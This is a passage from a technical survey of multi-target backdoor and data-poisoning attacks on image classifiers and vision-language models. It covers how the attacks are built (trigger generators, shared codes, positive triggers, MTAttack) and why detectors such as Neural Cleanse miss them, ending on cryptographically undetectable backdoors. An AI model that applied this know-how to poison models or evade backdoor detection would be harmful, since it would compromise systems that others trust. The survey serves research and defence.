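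Each attack takes one pass through the small generator network and, unlike PGD, needs no gradients from the classifier. The generator is therefore the backdoor key, and anyone who has it can compute a trigger for an image that neither network was trained on. The triggers are so faint that Doan and colleagues multiplied them by 50 to make them visible in their figures.

The attacker must change the pixel values before the image reaches the classifier. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave physical versions of the attack to later work.

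### Results over every wrong class

Doan and colleagues tested every test image with every wrong class, which makes 90,000 attacks for the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The results with 10% of the training data poisoned were as follows.

| Dataset | Classes | Marksman: attack success | Marksman: clean accuracy | Patches: attack success | Patches: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% | 98.3% | 29.8% | 97.5% |
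| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 94.3% | 48.7% | 93.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 99.7% | 97.9% | 37.6% | 95.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 99.9% | 57.5% | 0.3% | 57.7% |

The patches had practically no effect on Tiny ImageNet. A clean model misclassifies about 42% of those images, and if the attacker targets each of the 199 wrong classes in turn, these mistakes alone produce a success rate of about 0.2%. Such mistakes therefore add almost nothing to Marksman's 99.9% success rate.

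Marksman also succeeded about equally often for every class. Its lowest success rate for any class on CIFAR-10 was 99.9%, whereas the patches' rates ranged from 36.2% to 74.4%. The reflections varied even more on MNIST, from 0.6% for one digit to 95.4% for another. An attacker using patches or reflections therefore could not reliably produce every class.

The 10% comparison understates how well the simpler attacks work, because Marksman's attacker trains the model and can poison as much of the data as they like. With half the data poisoned, the patches succeeded between 95.1% and 99.6% of the time on the four datasets, and the warps reached 99.9% on three of them.

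Marksman's advantage at that level is its clean accuracy, which was 94.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.2% for the patches, 91.0% for the reflections and 92.0% for the warps. On Tiny ImageNet it was 57.7%, compared with 52.7% for the patches, 42.9% for the reflections and 54.8% for the warps. These accuracies are safer to compare than the drops in accuracy that the paper also lists, because the CIFAR-10 drops imply two different clean models, with accuracies of 94.0% and 94.8%. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect might well reject the model backdoored with patches but would have no reason to reject Marksman's.

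Marksman did less well on the harder task of attacking object detectors, which find any number of objects in a picture and give each a position and a class. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) used it as a baseline for such attacks. Marksman handled many targets better than patches did, but it was still not effective enough. An attacker may, for example, want a detector to miss an object, which a list of target classes does not cover.

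### Neural Cleanse and its single-target assumption

For each class in turn, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class. A candidate patch consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel to replace:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

The size of the patch is the sum of the mask's values. Making the model classify every image as a truck should normally take a large patch, but a small one is enough if truck is the target class of a backdoor, because the backdoor gives the model a shortcut to that class. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class whose patch is abnormally small.

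*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the calculation. It takes the median patch size and measures how far each size lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index is then

|smallest size − median size| / (C · MAD),

where C is a constant, usually 1.4826, that puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

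Suppose nine classes need patches of 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 65 pixels, and a tenth needs only 15. The median is 59.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the tenth class has an index of about 12 and Neural Cleanse flags it. Now suppose the attacker has planted a backdoor for every class, and the patches measure 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 pixels, with two classes at each size. All ten classes are abnormally easy to reach, but the highest index is only about 1.3 because there is no normal class for comparison.

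Experiments with simpler attacks had already shown this weakness. In *PoisHygiene* (2020), Neural Cleanse found none of the infected classes when there were 12 or more among the 43 traffic-sign classes. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), Neural Cleanse flagged no classes when every class had a backdoor.

Against the three-channel attack on Tiny ImageNet, Neural Cleanse found two of the three targets and wrongly flagged one class that was not a target. On CIFAR-10 it found nothing. Three targets stand out less among ten classes than among 200, but Neural Cleanse also missed a CIFAR-10 version of the attack with only one target, so the number of targets is not the whole explanation.

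All of Doan and colleagues' Marksman models stayed below the threshold of 2, but the experiment doesn't separate two possible causes. One is that every class is a target, so no class is an outlier. The other is that the patterns differ from one image to the next and cover the whole image, which is how the Narcissus trigger escaped detection. Marksman might therefore have escaped detection even with just one target class.

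Clean classes can look backdoored too, because some are naturally easy to push inputs into. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes how Neural Cleanse rebuilt a near-perfect "trigger" for the unpoisoned "airplane" class of CIFAR-10, and the trigger looked like an airplane.

### Removing the backdoor

The other detectors that Doan and colleagues tried, STRIP and spectral signatures, also could not separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Removal methods had more effect, but they also reduced clean accuracy. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy faster than it lowered the attack's success rate. Neural attention distillation cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 6.9% but left clean accuracy at 36.5%, too low for the model to be useful.

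Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances, worked better against Marksman than Doan and colleagues report. They call it ineffective and state that it reduced accuracy more than the attack's success, but their CIFAR-10 figures show the reverse. After pruning, the attack still succeeded 64.7% of the time, while clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 93.8%. Doan and colleagues also concede that their tests reveal little about how well Marksman would survive a defence built for it, since all the defences they tested were designed for backdoors with a single target.

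Some recent removal methods still have this restriction. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) work in feature space instead of pixel space. For each class, they compute the smallest single shift that would move all clean images into that class. They treat a class with an abnormally small shift as the target and retrain the model to classify images correctly even after that shift.

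The method works well against trigger generators with a single target class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced LIRA's success rate from 99.98% to 0.11% and the input-aware attack's from 98.81% to 0.38%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

To find the target, Iwahana and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each class's shift lies from the average, and on CIFAR-10 they flag anything below −2. Suppose m of the C classes are targets with equally small shifts, and the other shifts are all the same larger size. Each target's score is then

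−√((C − m)/m).

With ten classes, this gives −3 for one target, −2 for two and about −1.5 for three. Two equally easy targets would only just reach the threshold, and three would miss it, however small their shifts were. The measured scores for one target range from −2.35 to −2.92, which fits this calculation. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several target classes to future work.

### Detectors that allow for many targets

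A detector can avoid the problem by judging each class on its own. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a developer who has a few clean images and can query a model but not look inside it. For each class, the method searches for a trigger that makes the model assign those images to that class, by making random changes to a candidate trigger and mostly keeping the ones that help. It then scores the class by how well its best trigger works.

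Popovic and colleagues tested LIRA, including an all-to-all version in which every class is a target, but not Marksman. They report perfectly separating backdoored models from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the best trigger scored an average of 67.8% on all-to-all models and 15.8% on clean ones.

They detected LIRA's backdoor with a fixed noise pattern, even though LIRA's triggers differ from image to image. Training a classifier to follow a generator apparently also makes it vulnerable to some fixed patterns that work on any image. If Marksman has the same side effect, a search for such a pattern might detect its backdoor too.

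The method is harder to use in practice than the perfect result suggests. LIRA's average scores on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs fall below Popovic and colleagues' standard threshold of 95%. A lower threshold would separate the models, but a developer with a single model and no clean ones for comparison has little basis for choosing one. The developer also has to guess roughly what kind of trigger to search for.

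Many targets can help the defender, who only needs to find one. Popovic and colleagues tested the conditional version of the 2020 dynamic backdoor, which has several triggers and target classes, and found that older detectors tended to do better as the number of triggers grew.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) reports a similar result for backdoors whose triggers are ordinary pictures from an unrelated class. The detection score is the share of backdoored models caught minus the share of clean models wrongly flagged, so a perfect detector scores 1. With at most one backdoor per model, the best score on CIFAR-10 was 0.86. When all ten classes were targets, four of the five versions of the detector scored 1.00 on both ordinary and adversarially trained models. An older detector, SODA, scored 0.14 and 0.21 respectively.

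Detectors for other kinds of model also work against attacks with several targets. For models that learn from pictures and captions, *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) tested a detector called CASCADE on attacks with two targets. It scored between 0.985 and 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against MTAttack, which optimises several triggers together and gives each its own target, it scored 0.987.

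*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) describes a defence for models that classify points in a network, such as accounts on a social platform. It looks for planted points that are unusually connected to each other or have an unusual influence on their neighbours. These signs do not depend on the number of target classes, so the defence sorts the suspicious points by class only after finding them.

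These results show that having every class as a target protects a backdoor only from detectors that compare the classes with each other. They don't show that Marksman itself is easy to detect, because these attacks used other triggers, and Marksman's are faint and different for every image.

### Using the generator on another network

Doan and colleagues also tested whether a trained generator would work with a different classifier. They froze the generator, used it to make poisoned training data, and trained a new network from scratch on that data. They did this with two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG11.

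On CIFAR-10, a generator trained alongside a ResNet-18 succeeded 100% of the time against a new ResNet-18 and 99.9% against a VGG11. A generator trained alongside a VGG11 succeeded 99.1% of the time against a new VGG11 and 99.6% against a ResNet-18. On traffic signs, every success rate was at least 99.5%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 90.4% to 93.9%, depending mostly on the new network's architecture.

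The attacker therefore doesn't have to control the victim's training if the poisoned images get into the training set. But those images are dirty-label, so anyone who inspected the dataset could spot them. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) studies an attacker who can only poison data, and includes a clean-label version.

Doan and colleagues conjecture that the generator works on other networks because it is trained in nearly the same way as a generator of adversarial examples, which often fool more than one network. This is plausible, since the generator's loss is nearly the same as that of targeted PGD. If so, the patterns may already resemble the target class, as the Narcissus trigger does.

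If the conjecture is right, some of Marksman's success may come from the ordinary weakness of neural networks rather than the backdoor. Doan and colleagues reply that the two differ because only the attacker holds the generator. They also report that the success rate fell to zero when they trained the classifier without the backdoor. But trying a finished generator on a separately trained clean network would be a more direct test.

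## Reaching every target class through poisoned data alone

In Marksman, the attacker trains the model and can keep adjusting it until it responds to the trigger generator. An attacker who only contributes data to someone else's training set cannot do this, because the victim chooses the network and how to train it. The network has to learn the backdoor for every target class from the poisoned images alone.

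The obvious way to reach every class is to plant a separate backdoor for each. According to Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, dirty-label attacks on a single class usually need hundreds of poisoned images, so repeating one for every class of a large dataset would mean poisoning over 10% of it. Their attack often works with only two poisoned images per class.

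### Codes that similar classes share

Schneider and colleagues assume an attacker who can change some images and labels in a dataset collected from the web. The victim then trains a network on that dataset from scratch. The attacker never sees the victim's network but can download a public image classifier to use as a surrogate.

The attacker runs 25 images of each class through the surrogate and records their positions in feature space. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the directions that best separate classes, reduces each position to 30 numbers. The attacker averages these numbers within each class and turns the averages into a code of 30 bits. With μᵢ(c) for the i-th average of class c and mᵢ for the mean of that number over all the classes,

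bᵢ(c) = 1 if μᵢ(c) > mᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The trigger for a class displays that class's code. In one version, the trigger is a grid of 30 black or white squares that covers 3.8% of the image, in the top left corner. In the other, the attacker divides the whole image into 30 rectangles and faintly tints each with one of two colours. The attacker adds each class's trigger to a few randomly chosen images and gives them that class's label.

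As a small example, suppose there are five classes and three numbers instead of 30, and each number averages zero over the classes.

| Class | Average features | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 2, −2) | 110 |
| Dog | (2, 2, 1) | 111 |
| Horse | (2, −1, 1) | 101 |
| Truck | (−3, −1, −1) | 000 |
| Ship | (−3, −2, 1) | 001 |

If white squares stand for 1 and black squares for 0, the trigger for "horse" is white, black, white. The training set may contain only one poisoned image labelled "horse", but each part of the pattern also appears in poisoned images with other labels. The first square is white for cats and dogs, the second is black for trucks and ships, and the third is white for dogs and ships. The squares also match real differences between the classes. For example, the first separates animals from vehicles, a distinction the network has to learn anyway.

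Schneider and colleagues compared these codes with random grids, one per class. Random grids also reuse squares, but each white square stands for an arbitrary mix of classes, so learning one grid helps the model little in learning the next.

A code can also be too short. If the attacker used only the first two squares, cat and dog would share the code 11, and the attacker could not choose between them. Thirty bits allow about a billion codes, but Schneider and colleagues found that 30 bits were still too few to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes, presumably because classes with similar features tend to get similar codes. More bits would separate the classes better but require more poisoned images.

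### Results with up to 6,000 classes

The attack success rates on ImageNet, averaged over all 1,000 classes, were as follows.

| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Patch, shared codes | Patch, random grids | Tint, shared codes | Tint, random grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

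The shared codes helped most when few images were poisoned. With eight poisoned images per class, the random patches did slightly better. The network learned the random patches either completely or not at all, and only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit. A developer who stopped training earlier would have prevented that backdoor by accident. Clean accuracy was between 68.5% and 69.8% for the poisoned networks and 68.5% for a clean one.

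Success rates differed widely between classes, which is not visible in the averages. With 2,000 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 98% of the time for the median class but never for the worst one. With 5,000, the median was 100% and the worst class was still at zero, so the attack works for nearly any class but not all of them.

Schneider and colleagues also tested larger datasets, always with 12,000 poisoned images. The attack succeeded 99.73% of the time with 2,000 classes, 91.75% with 4,000 and 47.31% with 6,000. Their headline claim, that poisoning 0.15% of the data can control 6,000 classes, is therefore about an attack that fails more than half the time. Random grids did just as well with 2,000 classes but had practically no effect with 4,000 or 6,000.

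The number of poisoned images stayed the same, so each class had six of them in the smallest of these datasets and two in the largest, which may explain part of the decline. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since two images per class were enough for 80.1% on the 1,000-class dataset, although that test used a different network and surrogate.

### One poisoned image in a class

The most important experiment tested whether poison in one class helps an attack on another. Schneider and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into groups of 100 and 900 and put one poisoned image in each of the 100. They then added increasing amounts of poison to the other 900. The attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, even though each still had only one poisoned image. With random grids, the success rate did not rise.

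The attack still worked when the additional poison was concentrated in fewer classes. With 4,600 poisoned images, the success rate for the group of 100 was 72.77% when the other 4,500 were spread over 900 classes (five per class) and 67.72% when they were all put into 100 other classes (45 per class).

A developer who checks only the most important classes may therefore miss the attack. Suppose a company carefully inspects every training photograph labelled as its chief executive but pays little attention to those of other employees. If the results carry over to faces, the attacker needs to get only one poisoned image past that inspection and can put the rest among the other employees' photographs. The experiment doesn't show that the attack would work with no poisoned images in the inspected class.

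An attacker who takes over web addresses listed in a public dataset may control images from many classes but too few from any one class for an ordinary backdoor. Schneider and colleagues argue that shared codes also let such an attacker use all of those images.

The attack's weakness is that its poisoned images are easy to recognise. Their labels are wrong, and the more effective version puts a black-and-white grid in the corner. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for visible triggers could catch it, and that fainter triggers need more poisoned images.

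### Positive triggers: borrowing from a clean network

A network associates a grid in the corner of an image with a class only after it has been trained to. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang and Wong, 2025) instead uses triggers that push an image towards the target class even before such training.

They classify triggers by their effect on a network trained on clean data. If J₀ is that network's loss, a trigger δ is positive for image x and target class c when

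J₀(x + δ, c) < J₀(x, c).

A trigger is positive if it lowers the loss for the target class, negative if it raises that loss, and neutral if it leaves the prediction unchanged. A patch in the corner is normally neutral. A perturbation from targeted PGD is positive because PGD computes it by lowering this loss.

The attacker first trains a network on clean data and keeps it as the trigger generator. For each training image they poison, they run targeted PGD against this network, with the same perturbation bound as Marksman. In the dirty-label version, the target is a random wrong class, and the attacker relabels the image to match. In the clean-label version, the target is the image's own class, so the perturbation makes a bird look even more like a bird to the network, much as in Narcissus.

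After the victim has trained on this data, the attacker can take any new image, choose any class and run PGD again on their own network. They never need gradients from the victim's network.

An arbitrary pattern requires the victim's network to learn a new association for every class. A positive trigger uses associations that the network already learns from the clean images, so the poisoned images only have to strengthen them. Positive triggers should therefore remain more effective than arbitrary patterns when there are many classes. Huang and Wong report these success rates, averaged over the target classes.

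| Dataset | Classes | Patches, dirty-label (1% poisoned) | Positive triggers, dirty-label (1%) | Patches, clean-label (10%) | Positive triggers, clean-label (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 99.32% | 93.13% | 46.28% | 86.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.71% | 98.53% | 10.84% | 92.22% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 23.6% | 85.48% | 0.03% | 39.83% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.23% | 22.23% | 0.83% | 24.01% |

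Some of these figures differ from those in the paper's text, which gives 84.38% for dirty-label patches on CIFAR-10, but the pattern is the same. Patches with wrong labels work well for ten classes but fail with many, and patches with correct labels do poorly however many classes there are. Positive triggers also become less reliable as classes are added, so their lead over patches is smaller with 200 classes than with 43, but they still have some effect.

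On Tiny ImageNet, 1% of the training set is 1,000 images, or five per class. Raising the poisoned share to 10% increased the dirty-label success rate by about 51 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Schneider and colleagues did better with two poisoned images per class, but they used a visible patch. Their fainter tint also failed at that level, so a subtle trigger apparently requires more poisoned images.

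Huang and Wong also tried to plant Marksman's triggers by poisoning 1% of the data. The attack succeeded only 0.89% of the time on CIFAR-10, which looks inconsistent with Doan and colleagues' finding that a trained generator worked on new networks. A difference in the amount of poisoned data could explain this.

The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Huang and Wong tried all 16 combinations of four architectures for the generator and the victim on CIFAR-10, and the success rates ranged from 87.32% to 99.15%. But if a PGD perturbation computed on one clean network works on so many victims, another person with similar data might train their own clean network and compute working triggers too. Keeping the attacker's network secret would then do little to keep others from using the backdoor.

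It is also unclear how much the poison contributes, since adversarial examples often transfer between networks without any poisoning. Huang and Wong report that the same perturbations had a low success rate against networks trained on clean data, but give the figures only in a supplement.

### Why clean labels and many targets conflict

The clean-label version of positive triggers reached only 24% on Tiny ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to combine correct labels with many targets.

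In a clean-label attack, the image's own content already predicts its label, so the network may not learn the trigger. Attackers therefore usually strengthen the trigger, often with noise computed for each image. But this noise can vary so much within a class that the network learns no common pattern from it. It can also be too similar across classes, which is a problem when an attack has a hundred targets rather than one, because the network must then distinguish between triggers as well as detect them.

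Yin and colleagues extended Narcissus and COMBAT, two single-target clean-label attacks, to several target classes by computing a separate trigger for each class. The average success rates were 11.13% for Narcissus and 15.3% for COMBAT.

They conclude that a trigger should be stronger than the image's own features, consistent within its class, different from the triggers of other classes, and close to the natural features of its target class. The last property lets the network learn from clean images as well as poisoned ones, so the attacker needs fewer poisoned images.

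### Two ways to train the trigger generator

Both versions of their attack use a class-conditional autoencoder. Like Marksman's generator, it takes an image and a class and returns a faint pattern. But here the attacker trains the autoencoder against a surrogate classifier and then only supplies poisoned data.

The first version, the feature-spanning attack, trains the generator for each class on images of that class alone. The attacker takes an image and adds exaggerated fine detail from another, randomly chosen image, so that the surrogate becomes less likely to recognise its class. The generator then has to find a pattern that restores the class. With x′ for the disturbed image, t for the pattern, φ for position in feature space and μ꜀ for the centre of class c in that space, it minimises

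α · J(x′ + t, c) + β · ‖φ(x′ + t) − μ꜀‖₁ + γ · (visibility penalty).

The first term makes the surrogate assign the right class, which keeps the triggers for different classes distinct. The second pulls the images towards the centre of their class, which makes triggers for the same class consistent. The third keeps the pattern faint. The disturbance had already overpowered the image's original features, so a pattern strong enough to overcome the disturbance should also be stronger than those features.

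In a test on CIFAR-10, the success rate was over 99% with both terms suitably weighted. Removing the first term lowered it to 64.68%, and removing the second lowered it to 82.70%.

This version trains quickly because it uses few images per class, but its patterns fit the surrogate too closely. When the surrogate was a vision transformer and the victim was a DenseNet, which has a very different design, the attack succeeded 62.08% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

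The second version, the feature-migrating attack, fixes this by training the generator on images from outside the target class. To make a trigger for "dog", the generator learns patterns that move images of birds, trucks and everything else to the centre of the dog class. These images far outnumber the dog images, and the task forces the generator to produce strong dog features. A second stage fine-tunes the generator on dog images, because the attacker will poison only those.

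Yin and colleagues justify the first stage with a theoretical argument that the features of different classes are about equally strong. A pattern that can hide the features of a truck should then also hide those of a dog. The argument assumes that an image is about equally similar to every member of a class, which they say holds for datasets such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. They didn't test the attack on either of these, so the evidence for this version is its measured success on other datasets.

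### Results with 0.4% of the data poisoned

Yin and colleagues poisoned 0.4% of the training data in CIFAR-10, the ImageNet subset and a dataset of 90 animal classes. On CIFAR-10, this is about 20 correctly labelled images per class. With a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a ResNet-18 or VGG19 as the victim, both versions of the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.85 points. The feature-migrating version succeeded more than 99% of the time with every combination of surrogate and victim they tested.

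The victim models appear to have started from pretrained networks, so the results may not carry over to networks trained from scratch, the kind Schneider and colleagues studied.

The feature-migrating patterns sometimes work even on networks without a backdoor. In a control experiment on the ImageNet subset, patterns computed with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 29.72% of the time against a clean VGG19 and 27.28% against a clean DenseNet. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, so the patterns are fairly good adversarial examples on their own. Poisoning raises the success rate to over 99%, so it accounts for about 70 percentage points.

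None of the seven defences that Yin and colleagues tried stopped either version. Because every class was a target, Neural Cleanse was unlikely to work, and so was EBBA, which looks for a class with an unusually high score in the model's output. ABL and CBD try to train a clean model on the poisoned data, but the attack's success rate remained high. STRIP and IBD-PSC, which examine inputs at test time, could not reliably separate triggered images from clean ones. Fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy faster than it reduced the attack's success rate.

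### Comparing the three attacks

| Attack | Labels changed | Share poisoned | Classes | Attack success | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Yes | 0.15–0.62% | 1,000–6,000 | 47–99.7% with patches | Labelled training data and a public surrogate |
| Huang and Wong, dirty-label | Yes | 1% | 10–200 | 22–99% | Clean data to train a network |
| Huang and Wong, clean-label | No | 10% | 10–200 | 24–92% | Clean data to train a network |
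| Yin and colleagues, feature-spanning | No | 0.4% | 10–100 | Over 99% with a matching surrogate | Training data and the victim's architecture |
| Yin and colleagues, feature-migrating | No | 0.4% | 10–100 | Over 99% | Training data and any suitable surrogate |

The feature-migrating attack has the better results in the table, but the tests differ too much for a strict ranking. Only Schneider and colleagues tested more than 200 classes. When Yin and colleagues ran the universal backdoor on their own datasets, it succeeded over 99% of the time with 0.62% of the data poisoned. On that evidence, the advantage of their attack is its correct labels rather than a higher success rate.

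An attacker with access to the data can therefore wait until test time to choose the class, at least with up to 100 classes. All three attacks assume that the attacker has a large and representative sample of the victim's classes. This assumption is stronger than the small poison rates suggest, but it is reasonable for public datasets.

### One trigger with several targets

An all-to-X attack uses a single trigger to make a model assign images to X different target classes. As in an all-to-all attack, an image's source class determines its target. When only a little of the data is poisoned, success falls quickly as targets are added. In tests by Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 0.2% of the data poisoned, an ordinary attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

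Their improved pairings recover much of this loss. The attacker trains a surrogate, finds the average position of each class in feature space and groups the classes that lie close together. If cats and dogs share a target, the network can treat them as one group and does not have to separate them. The attacker then gives each group a distant target, choosing the assignment G that maximises

Σ d(j, G(j)), summed over all source classes j,

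where d is the distance between two classes in feature space. A distant target reduces the overlap between the features that identify the source and those that identify the target. With five targets and 0.2% of the data poisoned, the success rate rose from 50.7% to 73.0%.

Grouping matters most when many classes share a target. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, the attack did almost 24 points worse with random groups, but less than one point worse with random targets. With 100 targets there is nothing to group, and random targets made the attack about seven points worse.

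The method improves reliability by taking choices away from the attacker. One of its mappings for CIFAR-10 has airplanes classified as dogs and cats as ships, which may be useless to an attacker who wants airplanes classified as trucks. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers could fix the pairs they care about and optimise the rest, but leave this to future work.

### Several triggers for each target

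*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker choose among N target classes, each with M triggers that work independently. If a defender finds and disables one trigger, the others remain.

The triggers are ordinary photographs from the target class, converted to greyscale. One network learns to hide a trigger inside another image, while a second checks that the trigger can be recovered and a third checks that the combined image looks natural. The attacker then labels the combined image as the target class. On CIFAR-10, with five target classes and ten triggers for each, the attack succeeded 99.88% of the time against one ResNet design and 99.81% against another.

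Most results were similar, but the listed success rate for a test with two targets on a ten-class subset of ImageNet is 6.20%. This may be a misprint, since the rates for the other settings on that subset range from 93.20% to 99.80%. Saving images as JPEGs weakened the attack, reducing its success rate with four targets on CIFAR-10 from 99.70% to between 44% and 48%, depending on the quality setting.

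Hou and colleagues tested at most five target classes. Their method poisons only images from non-target classes. If every class were a target, there would be no images to poison, so the attack would need a different method to reach them all.

### Triggers that interfere in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in text, so it has no fixed list of classes. The attacker instead wants each trigger to make the model produce text about a particular subject, such as a caption naming a certain public figure. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that plant several such triggers during fine-tuning.

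The attack success rate is the share of answers that contain the right target for the trigger, and the target confusion rate is the share that contain one of the attacker's other targets. With four triggers made of wave-like stripes, the model LLaVA-1.5 gave the right target for 27.93% of images from the Flickr-30K dataset and another of the attacker's targets for 69.43%. If the model chose at random among the four targets, the figures would be 25% and 75%. The model had learned to detect a trigger but had hardly learned to distinguish one from another.

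The effect can appear suddenly as targets are added. VL-Trojan, an earlier attack with optimised triggers, succeeded 99.50% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL with one target, 57.50% with two and 0.05% with four. With four targets, 70.08% of answers contained a wrong target. These results are for COCO, another set of captioned photographs.

MTAttack avoids the confusion by optimising all the triggers together, before choosing their text. It uses the model's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into features. For each trigger it learns a reference point in feature space, and it adjusts the triggers and points together. One part of its objective for trigger i is

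−log( exp(s(i, i)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)) ),

where s(i, k) measures how similar an image with trigger i is to reference point k, and k = 0 stands for clean images. This loss is low when images with trigger i lie close to their own point and far from the rest. A second term, the squared distance to that point, gathers them into a tight cluster.

A trigger moves images into a region of feature space that the model has not seen before, and fine-tuning then attaches the attacker's text to that region, so the clusters don't have to lie near real pictures of the target. The attacker can therefore reuse the same triggers with different text in a new training run. When Wang, Pang and colleagues replaced the captions about people with descriptions of road signs, harmful behaviour or links to a website, the attack still succeeded at least 94.20% of the time.

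With four targets, MTAttack succeeded 95.55% to 99.43% of the time across three models and two datasets, with a confusion rate of at most 4.25%. Its improvement over simpler attacks depends on the model. On LLaVA-1.5, blending a different fixed image into the input for each target already succeeded over 92% of the time, so interference is not severe in every model.

The attacker needs the victim's vision encoder, which is often public, and must still choose the targets before fine-tuning. Four targets are also far fewer than the thousands Schneider and colleagues tested, and it is an open question whether thousands of triggers would remain separable in these models.

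### Defending against several backdoors at once

Having more targets affects defences in different ways. IBD-PSC looks for inputs whose predicted class stays the same when the defender amplifies some of the model's internal parameters, a sign that the model has overfitted to a trigger. Wang and colleagues combined it with a method for unlearning suspicious examples and tested the combination against two attacks, with 5% of the data poisoned. One attack used a separate trigger for each target, and its success rate fell below 40% with two, five, eight and ten targets. The other, an all-to-X attack with a single trigger, succeeded 5.9% of the time with two targets and 72.5% with ten.

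They explain that separate triggers amount to several ordinary backdoors, each with the weakness that the defence exploits. In an all-to-X attack, the network cannot rely on the trigger alone because it must also recognise the source class. This does not explain every case, since IBD-PSC also failed against Yin and colleagues' attacks, which use different triggers for different targets. Those triggers vary from image to image and resemble natural features, which may matter more than the number of targets.

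Whether an attack survives ABL also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. ABL first isolates training images that the network learns unusually fast, then trains the network to forget them. Wang and colleagues argue that this fails with many targets because the backdoor is then no easier to learn than the real task. With ten targets, their improved attack had a success rate of 61.7% after ABL when 0.6% of the data was poisoned, but only 0.7% when 0.2% was poisoned. An attacker who spreads very little poison over many classes may therefore be easier to stop than their general conclusion suggests.

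The universal backdoor was hard to remove after training. Schneider and colleagues tested four defences with 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images, and stopped any that lowered the model's accuracy by more than two points. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than ten points. Fine-tuning could remove the backdoor completely, but it took about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images, which is more than most developers could check by hand.

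Filtering the training data is harder when the poison is spread over every class. SPECTRE removes suspicious images from only one class, so it could catch at most 0.1% of the universal backdoor's poison on ImageNet. STRIP checks images one at a time, so the number of target classes matters less. It caught 61% of images with the patch and 32% of images with the tint, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean images.

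Wang, Pang and colleagues tested the vision-language attack, MTAttack, against a recent detector that ranks training examples by how suspicious they look. Its success rate for four targets was 96.80% after the top 20% of examples were removed. The rate stayed above 80% with further fine-tuning on up to twice as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

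## Cryptographic backdoors: any input, any output, and no detectable trace

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe backdoors that are undetectable in the cryptographic sense. They prove that detecting these backdoors is at least as hard as solving problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Researchers usually call a backdoor undetectable in a weaker sense, meaning that it got past the detectors they tried, and a better detector may still find it.

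As in BadNets, the attacker is a company hired to train a model. In this example, the model approves loans for a bank. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how any applicant can get a loan approved by changing a few of the least significant bits of the requested amount. It sells this help as a service.

The guarantee has two parts. First, the company can use the key to quickly alter any input, within the perturbation bound, so that the backdoored model f′ returns any output c the company chooses. Second, nobody without the key can tell f′ from an honestly trained model f. Marksman's attacker also wants the first ability, but Doan and colleagues measured how often their attack succeeded, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues prove that theirs works.

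### Undetectability and non-replicability

A detector D is any efficient algorithm that examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". Efficient means that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such detector, the difference

| Pr[D(f′) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(f) = "backdoored"] |

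shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. For large n, the detector might as well guess.

The definition has two main versions, which differ in the detector's access to the model. Black-box undetectability covers detectors that can only submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box undetectability is a much stronger guarantee because it also covers detectors that have the complete model, including every weight.

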